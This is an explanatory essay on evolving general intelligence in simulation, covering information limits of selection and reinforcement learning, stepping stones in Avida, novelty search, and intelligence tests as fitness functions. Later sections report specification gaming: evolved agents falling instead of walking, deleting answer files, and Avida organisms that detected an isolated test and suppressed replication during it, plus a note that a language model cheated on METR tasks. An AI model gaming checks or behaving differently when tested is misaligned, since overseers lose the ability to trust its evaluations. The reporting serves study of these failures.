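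Brains can evolve to be more complex without a more complex fitness function. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved the brains of simple simulated creatures for tens of thousands of generations, using a fixed fitness function that rewarded them only for crossing a maze as fast as possible. The minimum complexity of the brain circuits rose with fitness on four different measures. The result is modest, because the creatures were still specialists in crossing mazes.

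Selection cannot, however, teach a population facts that its environment doesn't contain. The rules of chess contain nothing about where water collects after rain, so no amount of selection for chess could produce a player born knowing where it does. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* reports the same limit in digital organisms. Genomes grew in worlds with a lot of information to pick up and shrank in worlds with little, where there was nothing new to encode and the old information became better compressed.

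A short description therefore doesn't hinder skill if the run has enough computation to work out the consequences, but a lack of variety does hinder it.

### Learning within a lifetime

A genome doesn't have to contain everything its owner will know, and it couldn't. The human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take almost 4 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

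The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the genomic bottleneck in 2019. The genome has to store rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Zador argued that this is partly an advantage, because compact rules tend to work in more situations than a memorised list. Many animals can still walk, hide or hunt with very little practice, and he credited evolution with most of that ability.

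Learning also brings information from the environment into the brain, and it could bring in far more than selection does. A person who retained just one useful bit per waking second would accumulate about 500 million bits by age 25. Over the same 25 years, by the simple bound, selection would add around one bit for the whole population.

The human brain did most of its growing in the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations. At Worden's limit of one bit per generation, selection could have added only ten kilobytes of information in that time, including all the changes outside the brain. He infers that human brains are mainly larger versions of the primate design, with very little that is new. This inference depends on his disputed limit, and Hledík and colleagues' ceiling would allow far more. If he is right, most of what separates people from their ancestors of two million years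 ago must come from using a similar design at a larger scale and from what people learn, including from each other.

If agents can learn during their lifetimes, the fitness function has to supply less information. It has to favour good learners, and the simulated world has to contain things worth learning. However, learning makes every evaluation longer, and what an agent has learned is lost when it dies unless agents teach one another or the engineer copies it to other agents.

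### Selection, reinforcement learning and prediction

Reinforcement learning has a similar bottleneck. A model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues, points out that each attempt supplies only a small, fixed amount of information, however long the attempt is. Supervised learning, by contrast, gets feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word).

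Schulman's team trained a language model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits, which a small set of adjustable parameters should be able to hold. The team froze the model's eight billion parameters, trained an add-on with only three million, and found that it learned as well as a model in which every parameter could change. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, from its 5.3 million attempts.

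The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token can supply up to 16 bits early on and about three later, once the model can guess most of the text. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives its single bit, or over a million for the longest tasks.

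| Method | One trial | Bits per trial, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, best quarter kept | one lifetime | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | one attempt | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, score from 1 to 10 | one attempt | 3.3 |
| Next-token prediction, late in training | 10,000 tokens of text | about 30,000 |

In the figure for selection, each individual's survival or death counts as a separate yes-or-no answer. The figure is slightly less than one bit because death is more likely than survival and so carries less information.

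These figures are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. The Oxford essay acknowledges that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is much less useful than knowing whether a solution worked. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that rewards carry few bits but separate them cleanly from the noise.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this to explain why language models often improve dramatically after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Pretraining has already taught them language and a great deal about the world, so a few well-chosen bits are enough to change how they use that knowledge. Earlier game-playing programs had to learn everything from rewards, which could take millions of hours of play for simple Atari games. The explanation is openly speculative, but it fits both cases. A simulation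 that evolves brains from scratch also starts with no knowledge, and it gets even fewer bits per trial than the Atari programs did.

Engineers can give a language model feedback that carries more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) replaces the score with written feedback, and 1,024 tokens of it could carry up to 17,600 bits. The model can use this feedback because it can already read. Under selection, feedback affects a population only by changing which individuals breed. Evolution strategies, which adjust a large network by scoring random variations of it, are also limited to scores.

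### What language models show about simple objectives

Language models are the clearest evidence that a simple objective can lead to broad abilities. Their pretraining objective is to predict the next token in a text. *The New Associationism* (2026) remarks that what made language modelling work was far from obvious in advance, and that "a deceptively simple prediction task suffices."

Language models get their breadth from their training text, because predicting the next word of a proof, a recipe or a court judgment requires learning something about each. According to the Oxford essay, pretraining covered thousands of subjects the engineers did not have in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so the models gained abilities that nobody had planned. By contrast, a program that became superhuman at Go through reinforcement learning could not play tic-tac-toe.

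This counts strongly against the idea that general abilities need a complicated objective. It does not show that a simple world would be enough, because the training text was written by people, and evolution and thousands of years of culture had given them plenty to write about. GPT-4's training text had about 10^13 tokens, or 3 × 10^13 bits at three bits per token. That is 300,000 times what the simple bound allows for the whole history of complex animal brains.

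An engineer could put the same library into a simulated world, but selection alone would still extract less than a bit from it per lifetime. The agents would therefore have to evolve the ability to learn from the text themselves.

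## Why rewards for intermediate steps matter

Selection cannot improve a population when every variant gets the same score. Suppose the engineer wants rovers that remember where they last found food, and gives a point only for a working memory. Say a memory needs three new parts in the controller, and each part appears by mutation in one birth in a thousand. A rover with one part scores zero, just like a rover with none, so the engineer is choosing parents at random. All three parts appear together in about one birth in a billion, which would take a population of twenty roughly 50 million generations. If each part earned its own point, each would take about 50 generations to appear and a few more to spread.

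An unrewarded part can also spread by luck, which shortens the first wait somewhat. But mutation keeps breaking parts that selection doesn't protect, so luck helps less as the number of parts grows.

Stepping stones are intermediate forms that small changes can turn into something more complex. A fitness function that scores only the final ability does not reward them.

### Evolving a logic function in Avida

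*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much rewards for intermediate steps matter in Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying errors cause about one mutation in every four or five offspring. The world has room for 3,600 programs, and each new program overwrites a neighbour or its parent.

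Executing instructions takes energy, so a program with more energy copies itself faster. A program earns extra energy by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Its only logic instruction is nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. It has to build every other function by combining nands, and the reward doubles with each additional nand in the minimum number needed for the function.

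| Functions | Nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, and a program can earn each one only once in its lifetime. Fitness here is partly implicit, but the experimenters choose which abilities to reward and list them in a table.

EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two input strings agree, is the hardest of the nine logic functions. The shortest program the team could write for it has 19 instructions. The team ran each population for about 16,000 generations and varied only the rewards.

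| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in each of these environments, so no single function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

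The zero in the last row is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer attempts don't explain it either, because the EQU-only populations had smaller genomes, bred faster and tested more variants, about a billion in total. There are about 10^27 possible sequences of 19 instructions. Many different sequences perform EQU, but evidently too few for blind search to find one.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation and found that EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions, so selection for those functions had already assembled most of EQU.

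An engineer who rewards only the target should therefore expect to fail, even when the target is far simpler than a brain. But the engineer doesn't need to know the exact route, since the populations still reached the target when some intermediate rewards were missing. It is unclear how many can be missing, because the experiment tested nothing between removing the rewards for two functions and removing them for all eight.

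Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they rigged the experiment by choosing a function that builds on simpler, useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply is a good defence of Darwin, but it is less helpful to an engineer, because nobody has a list of the simpler functions that general intelligence builds on like the one anyone can make for logic functions by counting the nands in each.

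Gradient descent could in principle save a lot of computation, but it seems to have the same weakness. The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues that it finds structures it can build through a series of individually useful steps and misses equally good ones that it can't build this way. If training error is the height of the ground, far more starting points lead to a hole with a valley running down to it than to an isolated hole of the same depth. The post presents this as a confident opinion and reports no experiment of its own.

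### Deception and novelty search

Without a list of stepping stones, the engineer could reward closeness to the target. Every variant then gets an informative score, but the score can mislead. In the Avida lineage, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Researchers call a problem deceptive when raising fitness leads away from the stepping stones to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

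They tested this in simulated mazes. A small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The evolutionary algorithm, called NEAT, starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. In one version, robots scored higher the closer they were to the goal when time ran out. In the other, called novelty search, the score ignored the goal completely:

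1. Record where the robot ends up.
2. Find the k nearest end points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day.
3. Average the distances to those k points. This is the robot's novelty score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest scores.

As a control, a third version selected robots at random. Each version had 40 runs on each maze.

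| Selection for | Medium maze solved | Average trials to solve it | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,000 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,000 | 39 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | – | 4 |

The hard maze has dead ends that stop close to the goal. If robots are scored by their closeness to the goal, one stuck in a dead end outscores one partway along the correct route, so its descendants take over the population. Scoring robots this way did no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search rewards reaching a dead end only until a few robots have been there. After that, robots have to reach other places to score well.

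The same thing happened with a two-legged robot, though the difference was smaller. Selection for distance walked produced gaits that covered 2.9 metres on average in fifteen simulated seconds, while selection for novelty produced gaits that averaged 4.0 metres. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, twice the best from selection for distance. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling over, but there are a limited number of these, so finding new behaviour eventually requires walking.

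One objection is that novelty search should fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley tested this in two ways. First, they removed part of the hard maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander off into endless empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because driving a little further into the empty space always counted as new but didn't help the robots learn to navigate mazes. Selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in only 2 of 100 runs, so the objection gives no reason to return to it.

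In the second version, the researchers kept the walls but described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of one end point. The space of behaviours now had 400 dimensions, and novelty search did as well as before. So the size of the space matters less than whether it is easy to behave differently without learning anything. A rich simulated world probably offers many ways to do this. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes the best-known example, the "noisy TV" problem, in which a search for novelty rewards random noise as if it were discovery. It cites a remedy proposed in 2024, which is to require that novelty also be learnable.

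Lehman and Stanley also admit that a population can keep finding new places to stop in the maze forever without doing anything very interesting. They suggest combining novelty with a minimum standard, and think nature may work somewhat like this, since every organism has to reproduce but can live in almost any way that allows it to. They add that there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

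### Aiming at images from Picbreeder

The maze designers put the dead ends there on purpose, so Picbreeder is a less artificial case. On this website, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of fifteen, and the software mutated those to make the next set. Visitors could publish the results, and others could continue breeding from them. A small network generates each picture by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its brightness.

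In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) chose six published pictures and tried to evolve them again with the same software. This time the computer selected candidates by how closely they matched the target picture. They ran the search 20 times for each picture, with populations of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
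|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The only successful attempt to re-evolve the eye took 4,840 generations. The networks for the re-evolved simple pattern and crescent were two to four times as large as the originals, because selection for resemblance had patched each picture together.

Woolley and Stanley give a convincing reason not to blame the failure on the formula that compares pictures. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose these images because they liked them, and a more accurate comparison with a skull would have scored them even lower.

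I don't think the result is quite as damning as it looks, though.

The targets were chosen from pictures Picbreeder had already produced, which biases the comparison in its favour. The skull's lineage involved only about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of fifteen), compared with 4.5 million in each failed run, but that count leaves out all the lineages on the site that never led to a skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder might never produce the skull again, but reply that the important thing is its steady supply of interesting pictures. That is little help to an engineer who wants general intelligence in particular, unless many routes lead to it.

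Supplying part of the answer also makes a fixed target much easier to reach. When Woolley and Stanley provided the correct network layout for the simple pattern and let only the connection strengths evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which replaces Picbreeder's human users with models that can interpret images, notes that gradient descent on a network with a preset layout works well on these targets. Aiming at a target can therefore work, but it fails when evolution also has to discover the structure.

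### Choosing a series of goals

Engineers have long dealt with deception by setting a series of easier goals, such as standing, then stepping, then walking. Lehman and Stanley accept that this can work, but object that someone must first identify those goals, which takes detailed knowledge of the problem and may be impossible when the final goal is ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* also claims that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its score is for guiding the search.

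Avida is the best evidence on the other side. Its reward table is in effect a series of goals, and it worked about as well with one or two of them missing. The disagreement is over whether general intelligence is more like EQU, whose components are useful and easy to name, or more like the skull, whose ancestors look nothing like it. Anyone who uses a graded series of intelligence tests is betting that it is more like EQU.

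### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps a score for performance but protects variants that are different. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. In the rover arena it would work like this:

1. Choose some traits to keep varied, such as the distance a rover drives and the share of its time it spends near walls. Divide each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells.
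2. Test some random rovers, count their pellets and put each one in the cell that matches its traits.
3. If two rovers land in the same cell, keep the one with more pellets.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its rover with a mutation, test the copy and place it by the same rule.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out.

A rover that hugs the walls and finds two pellets survives even if rovers in the open find twenty, because it competes only with other wall-huggers. If one of its descendants hugs the walls to get out of a dead end and starts finding thirty pellets, it may land in a different cell of the grid and replace the champion there. Selection by pellet count alone would have eliminated the original wall-hugger before it could produce this descendant.

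Some evidence suggests that the combination helps. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reports that adding quality-diversity search improves on single-objective evolution when the targets are known Picbreeder images. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication of their maze experiment in which novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact solutions.

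The worry about large behaviour spaces applies to the grid too. With ten ranges per trait, two traits make 100 cells, six make a million and ten make ten billion. The engineer also has to choose the traits. If none of them relates to memory, a rover with a partly evolved memory competes directly against rovers with no memory, and probably loses.

### Letting a language model judge novelty

Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models to make this choice. *OMNI* (2023) starts from the problem that an agent in a rich world can learn endless pointless variations, and that nobody has managed to write a formula for "interesting". It uses a model trained on human writing to judge which task is worth learning next. This beat both choosing tasks at random and choosing them only by how fast the agent was improving.

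Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the idea so that the model also writes the tasks:

1. A language model looks at a handful of similar tasks from an archive, including ones that agents failed, and proposes a new one.
2. A model writes code for the simulated world and the reward.
3. A model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
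4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from an agent that solved a similar one.
5. Automatically written code checks whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, the model may revise the task for another attempt. The task then goes into the archive as a success or a failure.

In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system generated a bridge with both, and the agent that had mastered moving segments learned to cross it too. These tasks served as stepping stones, though no engineer had listed them.

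Faldor and colleagues found that removing either the archive or the judgements of interestingness made the tasks less varied, but they ran each version only three times, so the evidence is weak. In another comparison, with five runs each, the full system produced more tasks that were both solvable and interesting. However, they used a model to classify tasks as interesting, so the result is partly circular. Each agent specialized in one task, and the team did not test whether any agent became more generally capable.

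These rewards depend heavily on how good the judge is. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that exploring agents have relied on models to judge what is interesting, without comparing the models' judgments with people's choices. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), human experts compared 50 pairs of research questions and preferred those based on real papers, while model judges preferred those written by GPT-5.5, which the experts often called narrow.

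*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that plausible rewordings of the instructions could shift a judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A change that helped one model could push another below chance. Giving the judges access to related literature or more time to reason helped little.

An unreliable judge is a bigger problem in evolution than in a single review, because selection keeps the highest-scoring candidates, including those scored too high by mistake. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports this problem in a search that evolved programs to find new one-to-one matchings between mathematical objects. Some candidates came with long, promising descriptions that turned out to be nonsense when the researchers tried to construct an example. These candidates survived when the judging model's score had little weight, but giving it more weight let randomly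 high scores disrupt the search.

Better models may fix the inconsistency, but there is a deeper objection. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that open-ended search has to recognise promising directions in areas where people have no experience to guide their intuition, and that it is unclear whether a language model can tell these directions from dead ends. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of discoveries will extend the model's judgement beyond its training data, but leave this for future research. A simulation that started with worm-sized brains would need such judgement from the beginning, because there is no record of which worms were on the way to general intelligence.

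## Using an intelligence test as the fitness function

If nobody can tell which worms are on the way to general intelligence, the engineer could breed from whichever agents are the most intelligent so far. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, proposed this in a doctoral thesis. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and intelligence helps with that only in some ways of life. An engineer who can measure intelligence can select for it directly, which Legg expected to be far faster. The proposal goes roughly like this:

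1. Give the agents a ready-made virtual body. Life took about three billion years just to become multicellular, and a simulation can skip that.
2. Test the agents on trivial pattern-recognition and interaction problems, and breed from the best.
3. As the population learns to solve these, slowly add harder problems.
4. Keep the old problems in the test, so that the agents' abilities stay general.

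Shulman and Bostrom, crediting Legg, suggest "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests" as a way around the dead ends where natural selection gets stuck. They also find it plausible that a test could judge an agent with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a natural lifetime.

An intelligence test is a series of goals, like the reward table in Avida, so someone has to decide which goals to include. Legg's answer was a mathematical definition of intelligence.

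### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that the better an agent can reach its goals across many different environments, the more intelligent it is. On every turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. Almost any task fits this format. In chess, for example, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes with a win. The agent's universal intelligence is

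**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E**

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score.
- π is the agent, treated simply as a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, including its rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
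- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. Agents that expect simple patterns should therefore do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

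For a fitness function, the practical effect of the weights matters more than their justification. The weights rank the chess computer Deep Blue near the bottom, below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The engineer wants that ranking, but the weights also give almost no credit for some real progress. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, mastering chess would add at most about 10^-301 to the score. An agent that got better at chess by reasoning better would also gain in many other environments, but an improvement at chess alone would be too small to affect selection. Legg's growing list of problems avoids this, since the engineer can give the newest problems as much weight as they need.

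### Sampling environments at random

Nobody can compute the score exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical version of the measure, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and use each program as an environment. A program of n bits appears with probability 2^-n, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives shorter programs roughly the right extra weight. They discard the about 10% of programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond in a turn. They run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores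 zero.

"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" tested a handful of learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns per environment, the programs ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, a program that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method, and MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it builds a complex model of its world and learns slowly at first. An engineer who shortened the test to save computation could therefore breed from the wrong agents.

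The ranking is encouraging, but these agents were all hand-written and differed greatly. A fitness function has to distinguish a parent from an offspring that differs by one small mutation, which takes far more precision. Giving every agent in a generation the same sample of environments helps, since no agent can then score higher by drawing an easier set.

### Why the choice of language matters

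Program length depends on the programming language, technically called the reference machine. A pattern that takes one instruction in one language may take a hundred in another. Even a small version of the rover arena shows this.

In each of ten rounds, food appears on the left or the right, and a rover picks a side, then finds out where the food was. One rover is a specialist that always turns left. The other is a general learner that spends four rounds exploring (left, left, right, right), works out the pattern, and picks the correct side in the other six. The table gives the share of the food each rover collects in three environments.

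| Environment | Specialist | Learner | Weight in language A | Weight in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food always on the left | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Food always on the right | 0 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Food alternates, starting on the left | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

Language A has a built-in command for food on the left, so the environment with food on the left takes one bit to describe and the other two take four bits each. The specialist scores 0.53 and the learner 0.50. In language B, each environment takes two bits, and the same learner beats the same specialist by 0.60 to 0.375. If the other two environments have equal weights, the learner wins as long as the food-on-the-left environment has less than 5.5 times the weight of either one.

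The ideal agent for Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, a theoretical construct that no computer could run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a different choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as you like, or bring the score of any policy a computer can follow close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". One of their constructions puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a fixed routine.

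The obvious alternative to that machine is a simple, natural one, but there is no agreed definition of "natural". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring a machine that some standard machine can imitate with a short program only moves the choice to the standard machine. Legg and Veness did get much the same ranking after several small changes to their set-up, though they tried only one language.

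Legg and Veness expect the choice to matter least for very powerful agents, provided they can practise first, and more for limited ones. This complicates an evolutionary run, which begins with the most limited agents.

So the formula doesn't remove leplen's design problem. Legg and Veness note that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic. They suggest that the best complex machine would resemble the real world, with each challenge as likely as it is in reality. That would be much harder to build, and the engineer would again have to simulate a world.

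### When a specialist passes the test

Changing the weights stopped the rover that always turns left from winning, but it won't stop every specialist. A third rover could follow a short list of instructions. It goes left in the first round, and if it finds no food, it goes right from then on. If it does find food, it goes left again. If the second left turn also finds food, it keeps going left, and if not, it alternates. This rover collects 100%, 90% and 90% of the food in the three environments, so it beats the learner under any weighting. But it would do badly if the food followed a fourth pattern, such as two rounds on each side.

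Legg and Hutter raise the same objection to giving human IQ tests to machines. These tests rely on the assumption that the test taker has more than separate tricks for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. That is safe to assume of people, but a computer could have only those tricks and get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else.

More environments help because a genome can store only a limited number of tricks. A population that has gained 20,000 bits from selection cannot have stored the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no problems. But if the problems are related enough that one shortcut works on half of them, selection will produce that shortcut long before it produces general learning. Environments generated by random programs probably allow many such shortcuts. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer,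 and they found that the very shortest made dull environments.

### Exploiting flaws in the test

An agent can also score well without solving the problem. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand reports of this from researchers who run evolutionary algorithms. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, several about badly chosen fitness functions.

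- **Falling instead of walking.** In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They became tall and rigid and simply fell over. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.
- **Tumbling instead of jumping.** Another researcher first scored creatures on the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head toppled over and swung their feet into the air, which gave them almost ten times the jumping score.
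- **Deleting the answers.** An algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty software had to make a program's output match some target files. One variant deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect marks to it and to all its peers. In another case a sorting program returned an empty list, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune is the most relevant here because they were trying to evolve learning. Their agents met various objects and had to learn which were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were food every generation so that no genome could store the answers. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network only had to reverse whatever had happened last time. Presenting the objects in random order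 solved the problem.

Even a careful test can fail. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. His system measured each new mutant in an isolated test and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test's inputs and did not replicate during the test. Ofria then made the inputs look like those in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. He finally succeeded by tracking replication in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

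These are anecdotes that researchers chose to send in, so they don't show what share of experiments go wrong. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers selected for something other than what they meant to. In most of their cases, someone noticed the cheat because the behaviour looked absurd. An agent that got a high score on 10,000 incomprehensible BF programs by exploiting a quirk of the language would be much harder to catch.

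Cheating also makes current AI systems hard to measure. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. An evaluator can publish the results under both scoring methods, but an evolutionary run would select undetected cheats to produce the next generation.

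### Hidden tests and tests of learning speed

One remedy is to hide the problems and change them often. If a hidden test stays fixed, selecting on its scores can still build the answers into the population. Suppose the test has 500 yes-or-no questions. Keeping the best quarter of the population gives at most two bits per generation by the simple bound, so the population could absorb the whole answer key in as few as 250 generations. Using new problems every generation prevents this, as long as the program that generates them doesn't introduce patterns that agents can exploit. The engineer also needs a separate set of problems that never affects which agents breed, to check whether rising scores reflect a more general ability.

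Another remedy is to test how fast an agent learns something unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter's measure does this to some extent, since an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. The best-known tests designed for this purpose are the ARC-AGI series from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first version, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a rule is applied, and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a verified score of 98% on this version, at $0.52 per task. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the rules and the aim by playing.

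| Date (2026) | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's context-management features | 99.9% |

People can solve all of the games. The figures come from ARC Prize, which doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The last two rows show that the software around a model can matter as much as months of progress, so an engineer would have to keep it identical for every agent. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the rise comes from better learning in general and how much from better handling of this kind of game.

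ARC-AGI-3 would work badly as a fitness function at the start. Even the systems in the table, which had learned from an enormous amount of human text, scored at most half a percent in March. A population with worm-sized brains would all score zero, so selection could not favor any of them over the others, as in the Avida runs that rewarded only EQU. The test could serve as a late stage in Legg's progression, or as the separate check that never affects breeding. Evolution would also need far more games than people can design by hand, so someone would have to write a program to generate them.

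Engineers can also combine several measures. If they scored each agent by its worst environment instead of its average, the rover that always turns left would get a zero, but the rover with the list of instructions would still beat the learner, 0.9 to 0.8. Selection would also stop if every agent failed completely in at least one environment, because they would all score zero.

Legg also worried that strong selection on any single score fills the population with close relatives of the current best agent. He and Hutter had developed a remedy that keeps agents with a wide range of scores, including poor ones. This preserves some variety, but the engineer still doesn't know which of the poor agents are worth keeping.

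### How much of the difficulty is computation

Legg thought computing power was perhaps the biggest obstacle. He suggested using a worldwide network of donated computers, like the one that searches radio signals for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 2010 Bayesian Investor argued in *quantifying artificial intelligence* that, with enough computing power, using Legg's test as a fitness function looked likely to produce a superhuman intelligence that would almost certainly be unfriendly to people.

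The AIQ set-up tests each agent in 10,000 environments for 100,000 turns each, with at most 1,000 steps per turn, so one agent's test takes at most 10^12 steps. Testing a million agents per generation for a thousand generations would take at most 10^21 steps. If each step counts as one operation, simulating the environments would take roughly a millionth of the computation used in today's largest training run.

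Running the agents takes much more compute. At fifty actions per simulated second, a honeybee-sized brain uses 2 × 10^7 FLOP per turn, so the whole thousand-generation run takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2% of the largest training run. Human-sized brains would need 2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the largest training run. A thousand generations is very few, since even the harshest selection would add only 20,000 bits of information. A million generations with bee-sized brains would take about twenty times the compute of the largest training run.

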